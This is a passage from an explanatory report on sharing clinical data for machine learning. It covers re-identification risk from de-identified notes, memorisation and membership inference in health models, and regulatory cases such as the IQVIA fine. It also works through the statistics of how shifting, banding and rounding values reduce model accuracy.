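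Notes can also reveal facts they don't state. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested this on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They removed identifiers with a standard program and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. No patient had notes in both the training and test data.

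The predictions beat chance for all six facts, even with only 1,000 training examples. They were right about sex more than 99.7 per cent of the time. The researchers then looked up everyone in a patient database who matched the predictions and picked one at random. At best, this found the right person 0.34 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0091 per cent for an attacker who always guessed the most common answers.

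The real risk could be lower or higher than this low rate. Jiang and colleagues gave the attacker a complete patient database and plenty of original notes for training, which few outsiders have. A larger database would also have contained more people with the same six characteristics. But BERT is tiny by current standards, and a real attacker would look up the final candidates online instead of picking one at random.

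In a separate test, the researchers predicted each patient's borough. The AUROC was 0.83 using the original notes, 0.78 using the scrubbed notes and 0.59 using the diagnosis alone. Scrubbing had therefore removed little of the information about where patients lived. A file with diagnosis codes but no notes would still contain the weak signal from the diagnosis.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that perfect de-identification of clinical text is impossible, so a hospital that has banded ages and binned results is safest withholding the notes. If a study needs information from the notes, such as whether a patient smokes, the hospital can extract it into a separate field and include that field in its risk calculation.

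### An earlier release of the same patients

Altering values also protects patients much less if someone can find the exact values elsewhere. Because INSPIRE includes a random half of the eligible patients, it probably contains up to about 3,200 of VitalDB's 6,388 operations. Anyone who linked the two datasets could attach VitalDB's unrounded results to INSPIRE's longer histories, which include blood tests from six months before the first admission to six months after the last discharge.

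Leaving these operations out of INSPIRE would have made the dataset about 2 per cent smaller. The team could still have used them internally to check the data before release.

Two altered files can also reveal more together than either does alone. If one gives a patient's age as 70–74 and another gives it as 68–72, she must be between 70 and 72. Creatinine ranges of 1.20–1.39 and 1.30–1.49 for the same blood sample narrow the value to 1.30–1.39. A hospital should therefore use the same bands and ranges in every release, and keep a list of the patients whose data it has already released.

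### Models that memorise records

A model trained on patient data may reproduce details of an individual record, which researchers call memorisation. This matters to anyone who plans to share a trained model but keep the data private.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) introduces six tests for models trained on structured health records. The researchers applied the tests to EHRMamba2, which continues a patient's record from a list of earlier codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests. The model had been trained on MIMIC-IV, so they could compare its output with the real records.

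One test checked whether the model could predict a sensitive condition from the beginning of a patient's record, with any codes directly related to that condition removed. The table gives the AUROC.

| Information given | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| First 10 codes | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| First 20 codes | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
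| First 50 codes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The researchers generated many continuations for each patient and flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30 per cent of the continuations. With age alone, they flagged nobody. With 50 codes, they flagged 202 patients for mental illness, and 72 per cent of them had the diagnosis.

A model that has learned some medicine should also predict more accurately when it has more information, so greater accuracy doesn't prove memorisation. One flagged patient had a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Tonekaboni and colleagues were more worried by the case of another flagged patient, a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little else on record, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of continuations.

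To test whether a prediction came from one memorised person or a general pattern, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If the prediction came from one memorised person, a small change in age should make it disappear. In two examples, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests a general pattern.

Other tests showed little leakage. The continuations closest to real records were mostly routine laboratory tests with normal results. The researchers also tried to recover sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal summaries of patients, but did no better than chance.

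Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, argues that an attacker who must already know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests poses "very little risk of harm". She told Ouyang, in *MIT scientists, including an IMES faculty member, investigate memorization risk*, that someone with that much of a patient's record has little reason to attack a model for more. Her argument is less persuasive if the attacker is an insurer that has only one old blood panel.

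### Patients whose presence a model reveals

Tonekaboni and colleagues also tried to tell which of 10,000 records the model had been trained on, and found no significant difference between the training records and the others. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, Nature, June 2026), a much larger study of seven datasets of medical images, ECGs and health records, shows why such an average can be misleading.

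For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models on different random halves of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on any given record. Models tend to make slightly more confident predictions for records they trained on. For each record, the researchers calculated how often a model trained on it was more confident than a model that wasn't, and they gave each patient the score of their most exposed record. A score of 0.5 means an attacker can only guess whether the patient's data was used for training, and 1 means the attacker can always tell.

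On average, the attacks succeeded about as often as guessing would, but every dataset contained a few highly exposed patients. In a dataset of 418,007 emergency visits in Boston, some patients remained exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

The most exposed 1 per cent of these emergency records included 126 per cent more patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, than expected from their share of the dataset. The excess was 31 per cent for Black patients and 18 per cent for patients with cancer. Across the datasets, small groups tended to be at higher risk, probably because a model has few similar patients to learn from. The correlation with group size was weak to moderate, so other causes must contribute.

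Larger models exposed more people. In a set of skin images, the share of patients scoring at least 0.95 rose from zero with the smallest model to one in ten with the largest.

A successful attack of this kind reveals only that a person was in the training data. That may be harmless if the model was trained on everyone who visited an emergency department, but if all the patients had cancer, it reveals the diagnosis. Neither Knolle and colleagues nor the MIT team tested whether banding ages or rounding results before training makes patients harder to detect. An attacker with an exact copy of a record could round it the same way before querying the model, so it would be unwise to count on much protection.

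Knolle and colleagues recommend differential privacy during training. The developer limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise to each update, which sets a mathematical upper bound on the attacker's success. In their experiments, this reduced the risk for everyone. Under the strictest setting, however, the risk for a few patients exceeded the bound because it applied to single records and these patients had several. To prevent this, the developer has to calculate the bound per patient.

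They cite recent work in which such models lost little accuracy, but Knolle told Physics World (*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*) that hospitals have been slow to adopt the method. The alternative is to restrict who can use the model.

### Agreements, secure environments and random samples

Access control does not reduce a model's accuracy, because approved users can work with more exact data. The NIH chose it over removing dates, and INSPIRE combines it with altered values. INSPIRE's users must agree to use the data only for research, not to pass it on and not to try to identify anyone, and the hospital can end their access at any time. The hospital's review boards approved the release only on these terms. Lim and colleagues accept that some risk remains in all medical data.

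A data use agreement gives researchers a good reason to follow its terms if breaking them could end their careers. It doesn't bind someone who obtains a leaked copy, and ending a user's access doesn't delete files already on their computer. The UK Biobank data that appeared for sale had gone to vetted researchers.

A secure environment deals with part of this problem. Users log in to computers that the data holder controls, analyse the records there and take away only results that staff have checked. An insurer can't bring in its own file of blood panels to match, and nobody can easily copy a million records. But a user can still recognise a neighbour on the screen, and so can anyone who steals the user's password. Cohen and colleagues included stolen passwords in their simulation. Users will also want to take away trained models, which staff need to test for memorisation first. Secure environments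 also slow work down and can lack the computing power that large models need.

Random sampling makes an attacker less sure that a patient is in the file. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving researchers a random sample of the cohort they ask for, so that even someone who knows a patient has pancreatic cancer can't be certain the patient is included. INSPIRE's hospital withheld half of its eligible patients. If every record were unique, this would cut the success rate of an attacker who knew about the operation from 100 to 50 per cent.

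The doubt disappears, however, if the attacker knows a distinctive enough fact about the patient. Cimino found that an exact full blood count almost never matched a second person, so finding a match would show that the patient was in the sample. Sampling also leaves fewer cases for research on rare outcomes. INSPIRE has 1,581 operations that ended in death in hospital, and the full dataset would have had about twice as many.

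Altered values stay altered wherever the file goes. A file that anyone can download has no other protection, so it should withstand an attacker who has a patient's exact blood panel, even if that requires wide ranges. For vetted users in a secure environment, wide ranges add less protection but reduce model accuracy just as much. Jiang and colleagues likewise want access rules to become stricter as the risk rises, with regular audits by outsiders. A hospital could, for example, offer a heavily rounded public version for teaching and testing code, and more exact data to approved projects.

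### The IQVIA fine

A 2026 case in Italy showed how a regulator may treat a low risk score. On 23 September, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued a decision against the Italian arm of IQVIA, a health data company (*Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026*, 2026). EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* reports the EUR 7 million fine and lists the GDPR articles involved, including those on health data, privacy by design and impact assessments. According to imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026), the case followed inspections in April 2025 and also covered a data breach that the company had reported.

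*Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) summarises the reasoning. IQVIA held records of one million patients from 800 family doctors, with some records dating back to 2001. An add-on to the doctors' software extracted the records, and the doctors received their software licence free. The company had replaced names with codes and considered the data anonymous.

Each patient kept the same code over time, which linked all their diagnoses, prescriptions and tests, along with their year of birth, sex and location. The Garante held that this made it possible to single patients out and identify them by reasonable means. IQVIA pointed to an assessment that used k-anonymity and gave a final risk value of 3, which it called low. The Garante replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the fields and can leave a risk in the others. It also held that the ability to identify patients is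 enough, whether or not the company intends to use it.

The add-on also failed to remove names, tax codes and addresses that doctors had typed into free-text fields, so the database contained direct identifiers for 3,370 patients.

If IQVIA wants to continue, it has 120 days to make its processing compliant, or the doctors must anonymise the records themselves. The company reserved the right to appeal in its reply, published in Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

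INSPIRE is subject to Korean law and differs in important ways, since it has no locations or calendar dates and its results are rounded. But it also keeps one code per patient, and its reported k-anonymity value covers only some of the fields. A European hospital that wanted to call a similar file anonymous would need to show what happens when an attacker has the blood results.

### What European regulators ask for in late 2026

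The Garante applied three tests that European regulators have used since 2014. Data are anonymous only if nobody can single out a person, link records about the same person or infer new facts about someone. Uniqueness and k-anonymity address the first test. Cohen and colleagues note that neither the GDPR nor the French regulator, CNIL, gives a number for an acceptably low risk, so a hospital can't simply aim for a particular k.

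The EDPB's draft guidelines don't remove that uncertainty. Their test applies to every patient, so a low average risk is a poor defence if even 1 per cent of patients are unique.

Under the September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, a recipient who has no means of identifying patients may be able to argue that the data it holds are not personal data. The Garante decided that IQVIA couldn't use this argument, because it had chosen the add-on, paid the software company and owned the database. An institute that only receives a finished file has a stronger case.

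A hospital that can't show its data are anonymous may still share them under the GDPR as pseudonymised data if it has a legal basis and keeps suitable safeguards in place. In May 2026, CNIL fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million over two health databases that CNIL had authorised, one of them supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies. According to CNIL's *Health data* (2026), the company had not respected guarantees meant to limit the risks to patients.

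## Calculating how much signal is lost

A hospital can estimate much of the signal loss before anyone trains a model by comparing the spread of patients' true values with the size of the shifts or the width of the ranges. Shifting ages by three years makes little difference in data on adults, but it can seriously distort data on children.

Statisticians measure spread by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The calculations are simplest for a linear model with one predictor, such as a model in which blood pressure rises by the same amount with each year of age.

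### Random shifts flatten the slope

If a hospital shifts each age by a random amount between −D and +D years, with every amount equally likely, the shifts have a variance of D²/3. The shifts are independent of the true ages, so their variances add. If the true ages have a standard deviation of s, the released ages have a variance of s² + D²/3.

The slope of the fitted line equals the covariance of age and outcome (how much they vary together) divided by the variance of age. On average, random shifts leave the covariance unchanged and increase the variance, so the slope shrinks by this factor:

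s² ÷ (s² + D²/3)

McCoy, Wooten and Peterson (2026), in *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data*, call it the reliability ratio. The table shows this ratio for adults whose ages have a standard deviation of 18 years, about what an even spread from 18 to 80 would give, and for children whose ages have a standard deviation of 4 years.

| Shift | Added variance | Effect kept, adults | Effect kept, children |
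| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±1 year | 0.3 | 99.9% | 98% |
| ±3 years | 3.0 | 99% | 84% |
| ±5 years | 8.3 | 97% | 66% |
| ±10 years | 33.3 | 91% | 32% |

If children's blood pressure rises by 2 mmHg a year, a model trained on ages shifted by up to 3 years would estimate a rise of about 1.7 mmHg a year.

The line becomes too flat because the most extreme released ages are exaggerated. In a file of children up to 14, anyone with a released age of 16 is really 13 or 14. These children have the blood pressure of 13- and 14-year-olds, but they enter the model as 16-year-olds.

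The same factor applies to prediction. If exact age explains 20 per cent of the variation in the children's blood pressure, the shifted ages explain about 17 per cent.

Shifting ages by a whole number of years, up to D either way, loses slightly more signal than a continuous shift, because the variance of the shift is D(D+1)/3. At ±3 years this adds 4 to the variance of age instead of 3, and 80 per cent of the effect remains in the children.

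In the formula, s is the spread of ages among the patients whose ages the hospital shifted. If the hospital first extracts patients aged 65 to 74 and then shifts their ages by up to 3 years, only 74 per cent of the effect remains. For babies spread evenly over their first year, a shift of up to 1,000 days would leave about 3 per cent, which helps explain the distorted bronchiolitis results in Paris.

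### Bands keep the slope but blur the patient

When ages are evenly spread within a band w years wide, the variance inside the band is w²/12. Banding removes this variance because everyone in the band is assigned the same age. The table shows the share of age's linear explanatory power that remains.

| Band | Variance lost | Kept, adults | Kept, children | Shift with the same variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
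| 5 years | 2.1 | 99% | 87% | ±2.5 years |
| 10 years | 8.3 | 97% | 48% | ±5 years |
| 20 years | 33.3 | 90% | none | ±10 years |

A 20-year band would put all the children in one group, so their ages would be useless to a model.

For adults, a 20-year band and a shift of ±10 years reduce the accuracy of predictions by almost the same amount. However, the shift cuts the estimated slope for age to 91 per cent of its true value, while the band leaves it roughly right if each band is represented by the average age of its patients.

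Suppose adults' blood pressure rises by 0.5 mmHg a year. Patients aged 60 to 69 have an average age of 64.5, and those aged 70 to 79 an average of 74.5. The two groups' average blood pressures differ by 5 mmHg and their average ages by ten years, which gives the correct slope of 0.5 mmHg a year. Individual predictions are less precise, because a 70-year-old and a 79-year-old get the same prediction, which is 2.25 mmHg too high for the first and 2.25 mmHg too low for the second.

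Statisticians call the random shift classical error and the grouping Berkson error. According to *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies*, recorded values vary more than the true ones with classical error and less with Berkson error. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* reports that in radiation studies, Berkson error leaves a linear slope unbiased while classical error flattens it, and both make a real effect harder to detect.

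As with creatinine ranges, the midpoint of an age band is misleading when patients cluster at one end. A hospital should therefore publish the average age in each band, especially for an open group such as "90 or older".

Some hospitals might release only one row of averages per age band. Selvin (1986), in *Two Issues Concerning the Analysis of Grouped Data*, shows that a regression on such averages still gives accurate slopes if it includes the variable that defined the groups. If a researcher uses these averages to study creatinine and leaves age out of the regression, the slope for creatinine will be biased, possibly by a lot.

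### From two groups to twenty

Suppose the results of a laboratory test follow a bell curve and the hospital releases only whether each result is above or below the median. The average result in each half is 0.798 standard deviations from the overall average. The variance between the two groups is therefore 0.798², or 0.637, of the original variance, so about 64 per cent of the linear information remains.

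*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) compares splitting a variable at the median with discarding 36 per cent of the patients. In its example, a study of 50 people had an 84 per cent chance of detecting a real correlation of 0.4 using exact values. After a median split, the chance fell to 63 per cent, the same as for a study of 32 people using exact values. For a slightly different test, Selvin puts the number of patients needed after a split at 157 instead of 100.

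The calculation is the same for more groups. It squares the distance between each group's average and the overall average, then weights the result by the group's share of patients. The table assumes groups of equal size. *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power* (Hung and Kshirsagar, 1984) traces work on the grouped bell curve back to David Cox in 1957.

| Groups | Kept, bell curve | Kept, evenly spread values |
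| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 64% | 75% |
| 3 | 79% | 89% |
| 5 | 90% | 96% |
| 10 | 96% | 99% |
| 20 | 98% | 99.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few extra groups. INSPIRE's 21 levels keep about 98 per cent of the signal for a test whose results follow a bell curve, so a linear model loses very little from the rounding.

Splitting results into unequal groups can lose much more information. If one patient in ten exceeds a clinical limit and a hospital releases only whether each result is above it, 34 per cent of the linear information remains. A split also loses more when the distribution has long tails. Gelman and Park calculate in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third* (2008) that a median split keeps only about half the information for two such distributions. They find that comparing the top and bottom quarters or thirds, and leaving out the middle group, recovers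 about half of what a median split loses.

### Curves, thresholds and extremes

Researchers usually model yes-or-no medical outcomes, such as death, with logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds. For these models, the shrinkage factor is an approximation. According to *Testing gene–environment interactions in the presence of confounders and mismeasured environmental exposures*, it works when the outcome is rare and the true values follow a bell curve, or when the released values leave little uncertainty about the true ones. Keogh and White (2014) report in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* that it performs well in many circumstances.

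The formulas are less helpful when risk rises steeply. Suppose the risk of death is 1 per cent at 60 and doubles every ten years, reaching nearly 4 per cent just before 80. With a 20-year band, a model can only give everyone the average risk of about 2.2 per cent. It would be well calibrated for the band as a whole but wrong for almost everybody in it. With two ten-year bands, the averages would be 1.4 and 2.9 per cent.

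For some tests, both low and high values are dangerous. If low and high potassium are equally risky, patients above and below the median die at the same rate, and a model trained only on which half each patient falls in finds no effect. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* makes the general point that two groups cannot reveal a curved relationship.

The bell-curve calculation can underestimate how much signal is lost. Morera, Dane'el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, tested how well health literacy scores predicted the ability to read food labels in 612 people, mostly students. Exact scores explained 8.8 per cent of the variation. Scores split into low and high, with 69 per cent of people in the low group, explained 2.0 per cent. The bell-curve calculation predicts about 5.1 per cent for a split at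 that point. Much of the difference probably comes from the shape of the effect, which was strong at low scores, levelled off at 6 or 7 and reversed at 8 and 9. The split put the steep part of the curve inside the low group, where everyone was treated as having the same score.

Random noise also makes a curved relationship look straighter, as Keogh and White note. If both the true values and the noise are normally distributed, the curvature shrinks by the square of the factor for the slope. In a file of children's ages where noise leaves 84 per cent of the slope, it would then leave only 71 per cent of the curvature. Researchers have not settled how best to correct for this. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling*, published in August 2026, sets out a plan for comparing the available methods.

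Shifting ages makes a sudden jump in risk look gradual. Suppose a complication affects 2 per cent of patients under 75 and 10 per cent of those aged 75 or over, and the hospital shifts ages by whole years from −3 to +3. If ages are evenly spread, three in seven patients with a released age of 74 are really 75 or over, so the average risk at that released age is 5.4 per cent. A model would show risk rising gradually between 71 and 78. Releasing these ages as a single band from 70 to 79 would hide the jump.

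Pulling in extreme values makes the slope too steep, the opposite of the effect of noise, because the same differences in outcome now lie across a shorter range of measurements. For a test whose values follow a bell curve, INSPIRE's rule makes the slope about 4.5 per cent too steep. The error can be far larger for skewed tests. If an outcome rises by 2 points for each 1 mg/dL of creatinine, the dialysis patient with 8.60 is 15.6 points above a patient with 0.80. INSPIRE's rule reduces their creatinine gap from 7.8 to 3.1 mg/dL, so the outcome appears to rise by about 5 points per mg/dL.

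Grouping also loses more information when a test's results are skewed. If results become steadily rarer towards the high end, as in an exponential distribution, 20 equal groups keep about 95 per cent of the linear information instead of 98. Nearly all the loss comes from the top group, which contains the sickest patients.

### When one variable stands in for another

In a model with several predictors, error in one also distorts the estimated effects of the others. For example, an outcome might depend only on age, in children whose height has a correlation of 0.9 with their age. If the hospital shifts ages by up to 3 years and releases exact heights, a linear model with both predictors would estimate age's effect at about 50 per cent of its true size and attribute 45 per cent to height, although height has no effect of its own.

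Predictions lose less accuracy than the slopes do, because height recovers some of the detail about age that shifting removes. Shifted age and height together keep 91 per cent of age's explanatory power, compared with 84 per cent for shifted age alone. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss that the model has attributed half of age's effect to height.

Correlations are typically weaker in adults and do less harm. If creatinine has a correlation of 0.5 with age and the hospital shifts ages by up to 10 years, age keeps 88 per cent of its true effect and creatinine gets a false effect about 6 per cent as large as age's true effect.

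This matters most in studies of treatments. If doctors give a drug mainly to older patients, a model with blurred ages can't fully adjust for age, and it will attribute to the drug some of the deaths that age explains. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) warn in *Reflection on modern methods* that such errors can make an effect look larger or smaller than it is, so researchers shouldn't assume that noise always makes estimates cautious.

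Grouping can also create false effects. MacCallum and colleagues constructed data on 100 people in which the outcome depended on one predictor and not on a second, correlated one. Regression on the exact values gave the second predictor an effect of zero. After the researchers split both predictors at their medians, the second appeared to have a statistically significant effect.

Thoresen (2019), in *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization*, found that grouping values into ranges can make one variable appear to change the effect of another. In 377 Norwegian medical students, lung function rose with height at a similar rate in men and women. When Thoresen replaced height with a marker for the tallest tenth of each sex, being tall seemed to add 65 litres a minute for men and only 16 for women. The two tall groups had fewer than 40 students in total, so chance may have contributed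 to the difference. But Thoresen also proved that cutting two correlated, normally distributed predictors at the same point away from the median generally produces this error.

Gelman (2015) quotes a related objection from Gary McClelland, a critic of Gelman and Park's three-group method, in *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variable is a bad idea*. McClelland argued that efficiency figures for one predictor are irrelevant once a model contains several, because grouping changes the correlations among the predictors. Most of these warnings concern two or three groups. With 20 levels the false effects should be much smaller, although extreme values can still cause them.

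### Trees and neural networks

A decision tree's yes-or-no splits depend only on the order of the values, so the tree makes the same splits whether a hospital represents the band 70–79 by 74.5, 70 or the letter H, as long as the software knows the order. How much signal banding loses depends on whether a useful split lies inside a band, which the variance formulas don't measure. Random shifts also affect trees, because they put patients in the wrong order.

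McCoy and colleagues tested BART, a method that adds up the predictions of many small trees, on noisy inputs. They trained it on 100 simulated data points whose inputs had a reliability ratio of 0.9, and compared it with a version that accounted for the noise. The version that accounted for noise recovered the true relationship more accurately and did better on exact test data. On test data with the same noise as the training data, ordinary BART performed about as well. Near a jump in the outcome, it predicted a value halfway between the two levels, which is sensible when noise may have moved the input across the jump.

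Some machine-learning methods even improve when analysts group the inputs. *On the Effectiveness of Discretizing Quantitative Attributes in Linear Classifiers* (2017) cites an experiment with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats its inputs as unrelated. Grouping the inputs produced fewer errors than assuming that each one followed a bell curve. But only an analyst with exact values can try both approaches and keep the better one.

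Neural networks and other flexible models can learn from small changes over time, and the figures for single values understate how much of that signal is lost. If two successive results of a test have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference between them is only a fifth of the variance of one result. With 20 equal groups, grouping hides less than 2 per cent of the variance of each result but up to about 17 per cent of the variance of the change. No general formula covers everything such a model might use, so the hospital has to train it on both the exact and the grouped data and compare the results.

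### More patients

A larger dataset reduces random error but doesn't correct a slope that noise has flattened. Suppose the true effect of age is 1, and a shift of ±10 years reduces the estimate to 0.91. With 1,000 patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval might be 0.71 to 1.10, which includes the true value. With 100,000 patients, the interval would shrink to between 0.89 and 0.93, which excludes it.

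Adding patients can make up for lost precision. Van Smeden and colleagues report that a study may need 50 times as many patients when measurements are very unreliable. Mild grouping needs far fewer extra patients. For adults in ten-year age bands, about 3 per cent more would restore the ability to detect a small linear effect. *Categorisation of continuous exposure variables revisited* notes that a large study of blood sugar in pregnancy still had enough statistical power after the researchers grouped their data. However, extra patients don't help a model distinguish a 70-year-old from a 79-year-old in the same band.

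If the hospital publishes the range of its shifts, a researcher can correct the slope in a simple linear model by dividing it by the shrinkage factor. STRATOS, an international group of statisticians, stresses that such corrections require information about the type and size of the error. Researchers usually have to estimate these from repeated measurements, but a hospital that shifted the ages itself knows them exactly. The corrected slope better describes how risk depends on real age, but it would make predictions from shifted ages slightly worse because the flatter, uncorrected line fits those ages best.

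## What experiments found when models were trained on altered data

Experiments on clinical data usually don't directly compare models trained on exact and altered values from the same patients. Some research teams had only the altered values. Others also deleted patients and whole fields when they made values coarser, so it is hard to tell which change made the models worse. The Paris team compared the same patients before and after date shifting, but examined averages, survival and clusters, not predictions.

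### The INSPIRE mortality model

Lim and colleagues checked that their rounded data were still useful by following the method of an earlier model that predicts death from information available before surgery. The inputs were each patient's age, sex, height and weight, the surgical department, the type of anaesthesia, whether the operation was an emergency, about a dozen blood results, and the ASA class, an anaesthetist's rating of how ill a patient is, which starts at 1 for healthy people. They tried logistic regression and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Gradient boosting did better, with an AUROC of 0.944, which Lim and colleagues took as a sign that their alterations did little harm.

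They may well be right, since 21 levels keep most of the linear information in a blood test. But their experiment can't confirm it, because the earlier model was built on different data, and death is easier to predict in some groups of patients than in others. If exact values would have given an AUROC of 0.955 on INSPIRE, rounding would have lowered it by 0.011, and the comparison with the earlier model would not have revealed the loss.

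The ASA class may also mask a loss in model performance caused by rounding. Anaesthetists often know a patient's exact blood results when they assign the class, and the hospital released it unaltered. A model that has the ASA class depends less on the rounded creatinine, so leaving out the class would give a stricter test of the rounding.

Researchers could compare rounded with unrounded blood results using the operations that INSPIRE shares with VitalDB, but those operations probably include only about 28 of the 57 hospital deaths in VitalDB. With so few deaths, an AUROC of 0.94 is uncertain by about 0.06 either way. Testing two models on the same patients would measure the difference between them more precisely, but probably not precisely enough to detect a loss of 0.01. The hospital could make a much more precise comparison, because it holds the exact values for every operation in INSPIRE,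 including all 1,581 deaths.

### Results recorded as normal, high or low

Much coarser ranges can still support useful predictions. In *High-Throughput Machine Learning from Electronic Health Records*, Kleiman, Bennett and colleagues (2019) used records from the Marshfield Clinic in Wisconsin. Before sharing them, the clinic replaced every continuous laboratory result and vital sign with its position relative to a reference range, such as normal, high or low.

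For each patient, the researchers counted how often each kind of result had occurred in the past year, the past three years, the past five years and ever. Someone with two high sodium results this year and one four years ago would have the counts 2, 2, 3 and 3. They then trained a separate random forest, a collection of 500 decision trees that vote, for each of up to 3,586 diagnoses. Each model used 1,000 to 10,000 matched pairs of patients, drawn from a pool of 1.1 million. One patient in each pair later received the diagnosis and the other did not.

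The average AUROC was 0.803 for predictions one month before the diagnosis and 0.758 at six months. These figures don't show how much the ranges reduced accuracy, because the researchers had only the ranges. Their counts also made up for some of the lost detail. A creatinine of 1.5 and one of 8.6 might both be "high", but a patient on dialysis would accumulate many high results, while a patient with a single borderline test would have only one. The counts also show that a doctor ordered the test, which is informative even when the result is binned.

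Kleiman and colleagues matched the patients in each pair by sex and by date of birth to within 30 days. Their models couldn't use age to distinguish them, so the study offers no evidence about banding or shifting ages. The matching also makes their models' AUROCs hard to compare with INSPIRE's, because Lim and colleagues' model could assign older patients a higher risk.

### Choosing cut points for lung cancer

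Clinical limits are not necessarily the best places to divide test results for a prediction model. Henriksen, Van Daalen and colleagues (2025), in *Lung Cancer Detection Using Bayesian Networks*, tested this on 9,940 patients whom doctors in southern Denmark had examined for suspected lung cancer. About a quarter had the disease. The researchers used Bayesian networks, which represent variables as linked points and attach probabilities to the links. The inputs were age, sex, smoking and 20 blood tests.

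Some of the networks used the standard clinical ranges, and others used cut points from an algorithm that balances a simple set of ranges against an accurate description of the data. The table shows four of the tests. LDH is an enzyme that damaged cells release, and CRP is a sign of inflammation.

| Test | Median, cancer | Median, no cancer | Clinical cut points | Algorithm's cut points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
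| LDH, U/L | 209 | 192 | 115, 255 | 187.5, 212.5, 275.5, 417.5 |
| White cells, ×10⁹/L | 8.80 | 7.62 | 3.5, 8.8 | 6.2, 7.9, 11.2 |
| CRP, mg/L | 7.0 | 3.4 | 6 | 3.05, 13.5 |
| Potassium, mmol/L | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5, 4.4 | none |

Typical patients with and without cancer both have a normal LDH by the clinical limits. The algorithm split the normal range into several parts, so its networks could use differences that the clinical ranges hide.

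Using an algorithm's cut points instead of clinical ranges made surprisingly little difference. When a computer chose the links in the network, the AUROC was 0.756 with either set of cut points. When clinicians drew the links, it was 0.735 with the clinical ranges and 0.748 with the algorithm's. After the researchers deleted 10 per cent of the values at random, the AUROC was 0.006 higher with the algorithm's cut points for both kinds of network. The confidence intervals extend almost 0.03 either way, so these differences may be due to chance. Smoking may account for much of the models' predictive performance, since 92 per cent of the patients with cancer had smoked, compared with 69 per cent of the others.

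An earlier machine-learning model had reached an AUROC of 0.77 on the same patients. At a threshold that correctly cleared 95 per cent of the people without cancer, it detected 24 per cent of the cancers, while the best network detected about 21 per cent. This gap cannot be attributed to binning alone, because the earlier model was also of a different type. A fair test would have required training that model on the ranges as well.

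The algorithm set no cut points for potassium, amylase or lymphocytes, so each test had a single range covering all patients and was useless to the networks. This did little harm here, because patients with and without cancer had almost the same median results. A hospital that releases data for many purposes couldn't do the same, because a researcher studying heart rhythm would need the potassium results.

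### Models that bin values by design

Some newer models of health records put values into ranges even when the exact numbers are available. They are built like language models and treat a patient's record as a sequence of tokens, or entries from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has no entry for a creatinine of 1.37, so the developer may create one token for all creatinine results within a certain range.

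If a model's developer groups test results anyway, a hospital's binning matters only where it removes detail that the developer would have kept. A developer might divide each test's results into ten equal groups, but INSPIRE's 21 levels don't line up with those groups. For example, the level at the 10th percentile includes results from both the lowest tenth and the next. The same happens at the other eight boundaries, so about 22 per cent of all results would end up in a neighbouring group. These results are all close to a boundary, so the loss is probably small.

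*FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) compared six models of health records, each with about 120 million parameters. The researchers trained the models on data from a Columbia University medical centre in New York, which had usable records for about 5.3 million patients. They used each model's summaries of patients to predict 14 outcomes, including death in hospital, readmission and the onset of several diseases. Two of the models, based on the Llama and Mamba designs, turned laboratory tests and their values into tokens, while three others left them out entirely.

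The researchers ranked eight approaches on each outcome. With plenty of training data, a model that had no laboratory tests achieved the best average rank for AUROC, 2.07. Mamba averaged 3.79 and Llama 6.79. The best conventional model for each task averaged 3.43. Some of the conventional models could use a patient's exact lowest and highest results.

Pang and colleagues suggest that laboratory tests were less informative to these models than the timing of events. However, the models also differed in how they represented time and what they were trained to predict. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't isolate the effect of the tokens, so the rankings don't show whether binned values do as well as exact ones.

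The researchers wanted to try two models that Stanford University had already trained, but had to leave one out because they did not know the units of its laboratory results. The other ran on Columbia's data but did worse than a model of the same design trained at Columbia, partly because its vocabulary did not cover some of the hospital's codes. A developer who shares a model of this kind should therefore publish its units and cut points with it.

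### Nineteen versions of an emergency dataset

Researchers who test coarser ages often alter several other fields at once. In *Exploring the tradeoff between data privacy and utility*, Im, Kim and colleagues (2024) made 19 altered versions of a dataset from an academic hospital in Seoul. The data described 1,155 seriously ill patients transferred from other health facilities to the hospital's emergency department in 2019. The researchers trained a logistic regression on each version to predict whether a patient would stay in the department for more than six hours. The original model had 13 predictors.

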